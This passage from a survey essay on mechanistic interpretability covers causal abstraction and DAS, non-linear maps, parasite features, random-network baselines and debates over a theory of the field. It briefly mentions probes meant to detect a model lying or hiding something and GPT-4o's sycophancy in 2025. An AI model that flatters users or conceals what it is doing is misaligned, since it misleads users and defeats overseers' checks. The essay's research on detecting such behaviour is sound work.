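Researchers don't know the direction u in a trained network beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions. DAS then rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen number of rotated coordinates between pairs of inputs, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the two outputs agree as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the remaining coordinates hold activity that plays no part in the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version for the language model Alpaca that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

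*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and reported perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (when one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). Further analysis showed that the representation of entailment, unlike that of equality, could be decomposed into representations of the individual words. The perfect alignment therefore did not establish that the network had a separate variable for entailment.

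DAS rotates the activations, so it can find only variables that occupy linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test loses its content if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

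- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a perfect abstraction of the network.

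The addition example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a network adds three numbers and, unlike the one above, gives every input its own activation. To "find" the T algorithm, we label each activation with the value of y + z and a code number that identifies the whole input. An interchange intervention combines the source's y + z with the base's code number. If the two inputs have different values of y + z, no input produces this combination, so the map can assign it to any unused activation. We choose one that makes the network output the base's x plus the source's y + z. There are always enough unused activations because a whole region around any suitable activation gives the same output. The network then appears to follow the T algorithm because we built the addition into the map.

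A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and trained it on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. The algorithm outputs the second name if so and the first name otherwise. Swapping this variable between sentences with different givers should change the answer.

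The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of all sizes reached an IIA of 100 percent. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA before and throughout training. The two smaller models could also be aligned after full training, though less accurately than with random weights.

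The theorem does not cover the untrained models because it assumes that the network solves the task. In these experiments, the map itself must have learned the task. But training did not always produce a good map. In a separate test on small networks, one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent even with a non-linear map, and further experiments pointed to the map's limited capacity as the cause.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that had been trained to follow a known algorithm. The condition "(a and b) or (b and c)" is equivalent to "b and (a or c)", so two algorithms can evaluate it. They trained one small network to follow each algorithm at its second layer. With linear maps, the algorithm that a network had been trained to follow scored about 100 percent at that layer, while the other scored about 75 percent in one network and 65 percent in the other. With non-linear maps, both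 algorithms scored close to 100 percent in both networks, so the test could no longer identify which one a network had been trained to follow.

### The dilemma

Researchers who allow any map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. If they allow only linear maps, the test can fail, but its result depends on the assumption that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, which many of them would rather test than assume. Causal abstraction therefore justifies the claim that a network implements an algorithm only when combined with a separate account of how networks encode information.

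The same problem arose in the dispute about probes, where any limit on a probe's complexity needed its own justification. Many researchers had turned to interventions to escape the problems of probing, but interventions still have this one. Tiago Pimentel took part in the dispute about probes and also supervised the work on causal abstraction.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for linear maps. It states that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, and it counts the weekday circles as multidimensional linear features. The onion codes in small recurrent networks show that the assumption of linearity can fail in other models. The lack of counterexamples in large models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a search restricted to linear maps cannot find one, and an unrestricted search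 will appear to find them everywhere.

In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy. This is what one would expect if the model gradually learned a linear version of the variable. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis intuitively appealing for this reason, but they say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

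### Testing the map on new names

The results on untrained models suggest that the map may have memorized its examples. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still reached 100 percent accuracy, and a linear map did reasonably well.

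Requiring the map to work on new names is thus a useful check, because it separates the trained model from the untrained one. However, the small networks that evaluated "(a and b) or (b and c)" were also tested on newly drawn random numbers, and non-linear maps still matched them to the wrong algorithm. A map can generalize to new inputs of the same kind and still describe a computation that the network does not perform.

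### Linear maps can link unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a network's activation has two entries. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman" and has no effect on the output. The network writes "is" when the second entry is negative and "are" when it is positive. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1), and both lead to "is".

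Swapping the position along u = (0.71, 0.71), with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, gives (0, 2) by the formula from the addition example, so the network outputs "are". This makes it look as if the network chooses a plural verb for women, although it never uses gender. The swap along u has turned the difference in gender into a change in number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

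They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, and it worked on sentences outside its training data. The map was only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates after the rotation. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

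Nobody would propose that algorithm, but their other example had appeared in a standard benchmark. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to the tens column. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99 percent of two-digit sums correctly, but DAS with rotations had failed to find a variable for the carry. The more flexible map seemed to find one. Replacing this variable's value with its value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind produced the predicted answers with high accuracy.

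Two further tests suggest that the model does not use this variable. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map found reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1 percent. If the model relied on the subspace for carrying, removing it should have caused many more mistakes, though language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

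They also plotted how the output changed as they moved activations around the plane that each map had found. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Researchers can use this plot to check a successful alignment, but Sutter and colleagues note that unrelated directions need not be perpendicular, so some parasites could pass this check.

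In an earlier, related dispute, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can combine a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't wrong just because it relies on a direction that has no effect. In a parasite feature, by contrast, both directions may normally be in use for different purposes, so looking for unused directions would not expose it.

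*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the map further by defining representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. This limit could exclude parasites that depend on amplifying a small difference between inputs, but it would not exclude the example with "man" and "woman", which needs only a rotation.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

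Even without a learned map, more than one algorithm may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every explanation of certain kinds. They matched variables directly to groups of neurons, so no rotation or non-linear map could distort the result.

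There is more than one way to build exclusive-or from simpler steps. One way is to compute "a or b" and "a and b", then require the first to be true and the second false. Another is to compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then require either to be true. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms. Both reached an IIA of 100 percent, and each fitted perfectly in several places in the network.

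They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits that compute exclusive-or on their own. They found many circuits that made no errors, and for each one they found several consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps.

A network can contain redundant pathways, so several circuits might each be sufficient. But a claim that the network "implements" one of the algorithms needs evidence against the other, and the standard measure cannot provide it because both algorithms get a perfect score. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable.

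Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, just as different steering vectors can serve the same purpose. Several explanations can also be true together if they address different questions or levels of detail. The explanations in this experiment had the same purpose and level of detail but gave conflicting accounts of the steps between input and output, which matters to someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer.

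The evidence comes from very small networks and simple tasks. A larger task might rule out more algorithms, but a larger network has many more places to look for each one.

### Comparing results with random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

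*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, citing the results on causal abstraction in random networks and on autoencoders trained on random transformers. It adds a small demonstration with a randomly initialized copy of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the spurious correlations, but not effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a random network.

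The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of this happening under the random hypothesis is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Researchers can also randomize a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. By this standard, a perfect IIA from the most complex maps is not evidence about a trained Pythia model, because the untrained ones get the same score.

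The paper calls this a low bar. Comparison with a random network can show that a result depends on training, but it cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network perfectly. To narrow the choice, researchers can restrict which explanations they accept, or find interventions for which the remaining candidates predict different results. Testing fewer interventions never helps, because an explanation that fits all the tests perfectly also fits any subset of them.

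Preferring simple explanations helps only sometimes. In earlier experiments, many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers kept only the smallest faithful ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that a network may have one true algorithm, but argues that researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Without such evidence, it recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For the exclusive-or network, this would mean reporting both algorithms and all the places where each one fits.

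## The arguments over whether the field has a theory

Besides disputing particular methods and models, researchers argue about assumptions that most of this work shares, such as that features have directions and that only a few are active at once. Barez and colleagues conclude that each of the field's core hypotheses holds in some settings and fails in others, and that methods built on a hypothesis share its limits. They consider the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law. A critic can reply that an approximation is of limited use until someone can say where it holds.

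### A hypothesis or a slogan

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is older than the research it now describes. Psychologists used it in 1976 for the idea that people picture numbers along a line, but the phrase became common only after 2022. Lee and colleagues sort a selection of the recent papers by how they use the hypothesis. Eleven report supporting examples, six report counterexamples, and only one, by Merullo and colleagues, investigates when the hypothesis holds. Almost 40 assume it to justify a linear tool such as a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder.

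Lee and colleagues object to this last use, arguing that treating the hypothesis as a slogan leads to claims that nobody can refute. For example, a researcher might cite a theorem about the final layer and an experiment on movie reviews, then train a linear probe for deception in a middle layer. Neither result covers the new case, even though the citations suggest a shared foundation.

They give two reasons why evidence from one case carries over poorly to another. First, features with the same name can differ. For example, one study of "gender" turns "king" into "queen", while another looks for bias in sentences about nurses. Second, interpretability researchers regularly have to start again with a new model, whereas physicists testing a law can keep studying the same universe.

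The second problem would be less serious if separately trained models converged on the same representations. Barez and colleagues find support for the weaker claim that similar circuits and attention patterns recur across models. The evidence for shared representations depends on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

Defenders can also point out that a successful linear probe doesn't need the general hypothesis. If the probe works on new data, the feature is linearly readable in that model, and researchers only used the hypothesis to decide where to look. This is a good reply when probes succeed, but when a linear probe finds nothing, we can't conclude much without knowing whether the model stores such features linearly. Lee and colleagues similarly say that if the hypothesis is false for some model and feature, the experimental findings stand, but the reason for choosing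 a linear method weakens, because a non-linear one might have found more.

### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims about single cases. Each claim specifies a model, a location in it, a feature and a set D of inputs, as in their definition of linear representation, described earlier. The claim holds if some linear formula, Wh + b, predicts the feature with an average loss of at most ε. The researcher chooses ε and the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is.

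The Othello results are an example. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified square and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate. With ε set to 0.02, the claim that the network linearly represents "mine" and "yours" at layer 4 passes, with an error of about 0.01. The same claim about layer 0 fails, as far as a trained probe can show, with an error of 0.09. The claim about black and white fails at every layer, with errors of at least 0.25. Because that claim names color, a defender can no longer reply that color was never one of the "some" features.

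Whether a claim passes still depends on the researcher's choices. With ε at 0.1, layer 0 would pass too, so researchers should set the tolerance before they see the results. A claim can also pass trivially. If D contains only seven prompts, one for each day of the week, and the layer has thousands of dimensions, the seven activations will almost certainly be linearly independent. Some W and b will then fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The definition does not include a comparison with random labels or untrained networks, so researchers still need control tasks and baselines.

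A few researchers have instead treated the hypothesis as a statistical one. For example, they test whether activations line up better with attributes such as age and occupation than with shuffled versions of those attributes. Lee and colleagues note that such a test can reject only the specific alternative it includes. A better fit to the real attributes shows that there is some linear structure, but not that a linear description is the right one.

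### Whether models consist of features

This definition presupposes that a feature exists. Smith distinguished the strong and weak forms of the hypothesis while working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. He doubts that everything a model has learned is represented as features.

His argument borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If we explain how a chess player finds legal moves by saying that the player pictures the board, we still have to explain how the player finds legal moves on the pictured board, which is much the same problem. The explanation must eventually reach a mechanism that finds them without consulting another representation, and knowledge of this kind is tacit. For instance, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, in which case no single part of the program contains the reason.

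An Othello network may contain both kinds of knowledge. It has directions for the discs, but the rule that a move must trap an opposing disc may exist only in the weights that turn the board into moves. In that case, a complete catalog of directions would omit the rule. A catalog could also omit a goal for the same reason. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but nobody expects to find a representation of reproduction inside them.

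Smith accepts that networks represent many interesting things explicitly, and those representations may be enough for someone looking for a single example of worrying behavior. His argument counts mainly against certifying a model as safe by checking every feature. Defenders can add that researchers can get at tacit knowledge by studying the computation itself, as they do with circuits and causal abstraction. Showing that features are even the wrong unit altogether would require a clearly useful mechanism that nobody can describe as operations on features.

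### A scorecard for methods

A different group, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if it met ordinary scientific standards. Its claims should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. Its methods should find the same mechanism each time, even after small changes to the input. Its explanations should also predict which new inputs will cause trouble. The group rate four families of methods:

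| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. "Attention" means explaining a model's output by the parts of the input to which its attention gives the most weight. No family meets all three standards.

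A translation example shows why reproducibility is not enough. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor", and a model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model does this. If every doctor in their sentences is a man, the neuron could be detecting doctors or detecting men. Both readings fit every repetition of the experiment, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from the profession. Researchers can distinguish the readings by testing a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, because each predicts a different result. Lee, Liu and colleagues also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

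The ratings come without a scoring rule and leave out individual neurons. Methods are also hard to rate for falsifiability, because only claims can be true or false. For example, the claim "This network represents disc color linearly" was falsifiable, and linear probes showed it was false. A researcher using the same probes could make an unfalsifiable claim by never saying what score would count as failure. The table is more convincing as a judgment of how researchers usually use these methods than of what the methods allow.

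### Tools that favor simple features

Even a well-tested claim can be part of a skewed account of what a network computes. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network that learned a simple and a complex property equally well, yet the simple one took up far more of the activations. This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and training on the complex property first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a complex property can be computed in several ways, so its traces spread over more dimensions and differ between networks.

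This also distorts comparisons between networks. On a standard measure of similarity, a network trained on both properties scored as similar to one trained only on the simple property and very different from one trained only on the complex property. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies whatever its tools detect most easily.

Interventions don't fully correct this bias. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools, so they may never test a feature that those tools missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute, which makes it look like the only cause.

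Lampinen and colleagues give much of the reply themselves. The simple features do cause part of the network's behavior, so finding them gives real but partial understanding. Their extreme case, a system that computes on encrypted data, is generally too slow for practical use, which may be a sign that practical limits push networks toward simpler formats. They recommend starting from a full description of what the network does and checking whether the known representations account for all of it. That is easy for a toy network with two outputs, but nobody has such a description for a language model.

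### Whether the explanations would be too complex

Some skeptics believe that interpretability research is hopeless. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, summarizes their argument that accurate explanations become more complex as systems do, and that for the best models they will be too complex to use. He replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding organisms, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

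However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight of a network and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet still don't understand it. Researchers lack a shorter description of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's movements.

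Whether a network has a short description depends on what it has learned. If it has memorized a million random yes-or-no labels, no description of what it has learned can be much shorter than a million bits. If it has learned to add, a few lines may be enough. A language model probably both memorizes facts and learns rules, so the skeptics could be right that its isolated facts have no short description but wrong to say the same of its grammar.

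A short description also has to use concepts that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it and no human could understand it. They conjecture that people could understand most of what matters in a model's behavior, given enough time and good tools, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think the field can succeed only if some version of the principle is true, but they don't argue that it is true. The argument from complexity therefore remains unrefuted, though skeptics haven't proved it either.

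*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a less demanding kind of theory, one that could ignore most details of a network. For comparison, calculating the path of a turbulent fluid through a pipe is extremely difficult, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent using a single number, which they calculate from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. This approach suits questions about overall behavior, but it helps less in determining whether a model is lying on a particular occasion, because the answer may depend on details that the theory leaves out.

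### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field mainly by arguing that trained networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. They reason that a network that performs well on new data must have captured some regularity in its training data, and that it does this through a series of internal steps from input to output. An accurate description of those steps therefore explains what the network does.

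Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful. It is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated set of inputs. An explanation can fail the second standard even if it predicts every output. Their definition of mechanistic interpretability also requires explanations to be falsifiable and to trace causes through real parts of the model.

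This standard needs two additions. An explanation must also be brief, because an exact copy of the network would match every activation and explain nothing. Researchers also need a rule for translating between an algorithm's variables and the network's activations, and the work on causal abstraction showed that they can restrict this rule only by making an assumption.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no interpretability method is free of theory. For example, the TopK sparse autoencoder discards weak activations, so choosing it adds the assumption that a feature is seldom important when it is weakly active to those built into every sparse autoencoder. In their survey, Lee and colleagues complain about the same hidden assumptions. But a method can depend on a false assumption, so showing that every method makes theoretical assumptions doesn't show that the field has a theory.

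### Judging methods by their results

According to Simon and colleagues, the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases. On the pragmatic view, a probe that detects lies is valuable whatever its direction represents, and an elegant theory is not enough to justify a steering method that works less well than a prompt.

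Potts gives examples of useful results, such as the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue patterns seen earlier in a text), which led to better versions of a different kind of model. He also counts less formal study of how networks behave as interpretability. This lengthens his list of successes, but many of them then provide little evidence about theories of neurons or directions.

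Potts is less confident about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story there. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part.

The pragmatic standard works well when researchers can check the results. If they know which statements are lies, they can count how many a probe catches. They have no such answers when they want to know whether a new model is hiding something. Potts favors a long-term investment in interpretability because he expects that behavioral tests will eventually fail in high-stakes settings and that developers will then need other strategies. But a probe's past successes support its result on a new model only if there is reason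 to think the new case resembles the old ones, and that reason should come from a theory. Potts believes that "we urgently need scientific theories in AI" and compares doing without them to structural engineers doing without models of wind.

### Observation before theory

Others accept that a theory is necessary but think it is too early to look for one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to naturalists studying a complex system. Daniel Tan, who led the 2024 study of unreliable steering vectors, recommends what he calls "prosaic interpretability", which builds intuitions from observation instead of starting from a theory of networks or intelligence. He had searched a small Gemma model for the circuits behind refusal, found little of interest, and concluded that a model's internals are messy and that the field's best frameworks are incomplete and may be misleading.

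There is a precedent in biology, where naturalists described species and life cycles long before Darwin, who relied on their descriptions to explain them. But observation can also continue for a long time without leading to an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues mention studies that applied standard neuroscience analyses to computing systems whose workings were already known, and did not get the expected results. Researchers have all the data they could want in such cases, so a lack of observations can't be the problem.

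Observers also have to decide what to record. Someone who logs the activation of every neuron will collect different facts about the same model than someone who logs a list of learned directions. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that every method involves assumptions, naturalists can't avoid theory altogether, but they can treat their assumptions as provisional and compare results from methods based on different ones.

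### A mathematics of learning

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers, describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgment than on mathematical laws. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn to put it on firmer ground, much as physics supports biology. The theory would make four of the field's assumptions precise:

- Features correspond to directions.
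- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of a model.
- Each of them matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

The aim is to derive these assumptions from the training process and the statistics of the data, or to find out where they fail.

A result about classifiers shows what such a derivation could look like. Late in training, the last-layer activations for each class gather closely around their average, and these averages spread out evenly. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. With C classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common center, is

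−1/(C − 1)

which gives −0.5 for three classes and about −0.11 for ten. Researchers observed this pattern in 2020, and others later derived it from the usual loss function together with a small penalty on large weights. The derivation explains why training produces the shape, and it gives an exact number that experiments can contradict. But it concerns only the last layer, and the classes come from the training labels, so nobody has to discover what the features are.

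Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing images of dogs from images of cats by their pixels, and "honesty" is no easier to define. A successful theory might therefore prove that a model stores certain properties as directions without identifying which direction represents honesty. Researchers would still need experiments to distinguish honesty from the properties that correlate with it.

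Critics object that decades of work have not produced a theory. Those who expect one reply that large networks are recent, that researchers can measure everything inside them, and that other sciences also took decades. These are reasons for patience, but they don't show that the four assumptions will turn out to be true.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Simon and colleagues also appeal to history. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, and airplanes flew before there was a mature theory of aerodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824.

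These cases don't show that an explanation will follow, because we mostly remember the techniques for which one did. Phrenologists measured skulls for decades in the belief that the bumps revealed character, and no theory was ever found to support this. Newcomen's engine is also a less clear-cut precedent, because its builders had some theory to work from. The engine worked by air pressure and a partial vacuum, which experimenters had studied in the previous century.

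The comparison supports interpretability only if researchers can tell whether a method works without assuming the theory in question. Mine owners could see whether the water level was falling. Steering vectors allow a similar check, because a reader can see whether a text has become more formal. Probes and autoencoders are more like telescopes, since they produce a picture that somebody has to verify. Early users of the telescope could do this by pointing it at distant ships and waiting for them to reach the harbor.

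Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent with networks whose contents they already know. Linear probes decoded the Othello board accurately once the labels were right. Most of the autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed to recover the features of artificial data. Unrestricted alignment maps matched networks to algorithms that the networks had not been trained to follow. The analogy therefore supports some of these methods much better than others.

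A later theory also needs stable measurements to explain. Instrument makers learned to build thermometers that gave matching readings before physicists understood heat, so theorists had reliable numbers. Autoencoders trained with different seeds still differ in many of their latents, so two laboratories could give a theorist different lists of latents for the same model. Single neurons avoid this problem because everyone who records the same neuron on the same text gets the same activations, even if they disagree about what the neuron means.
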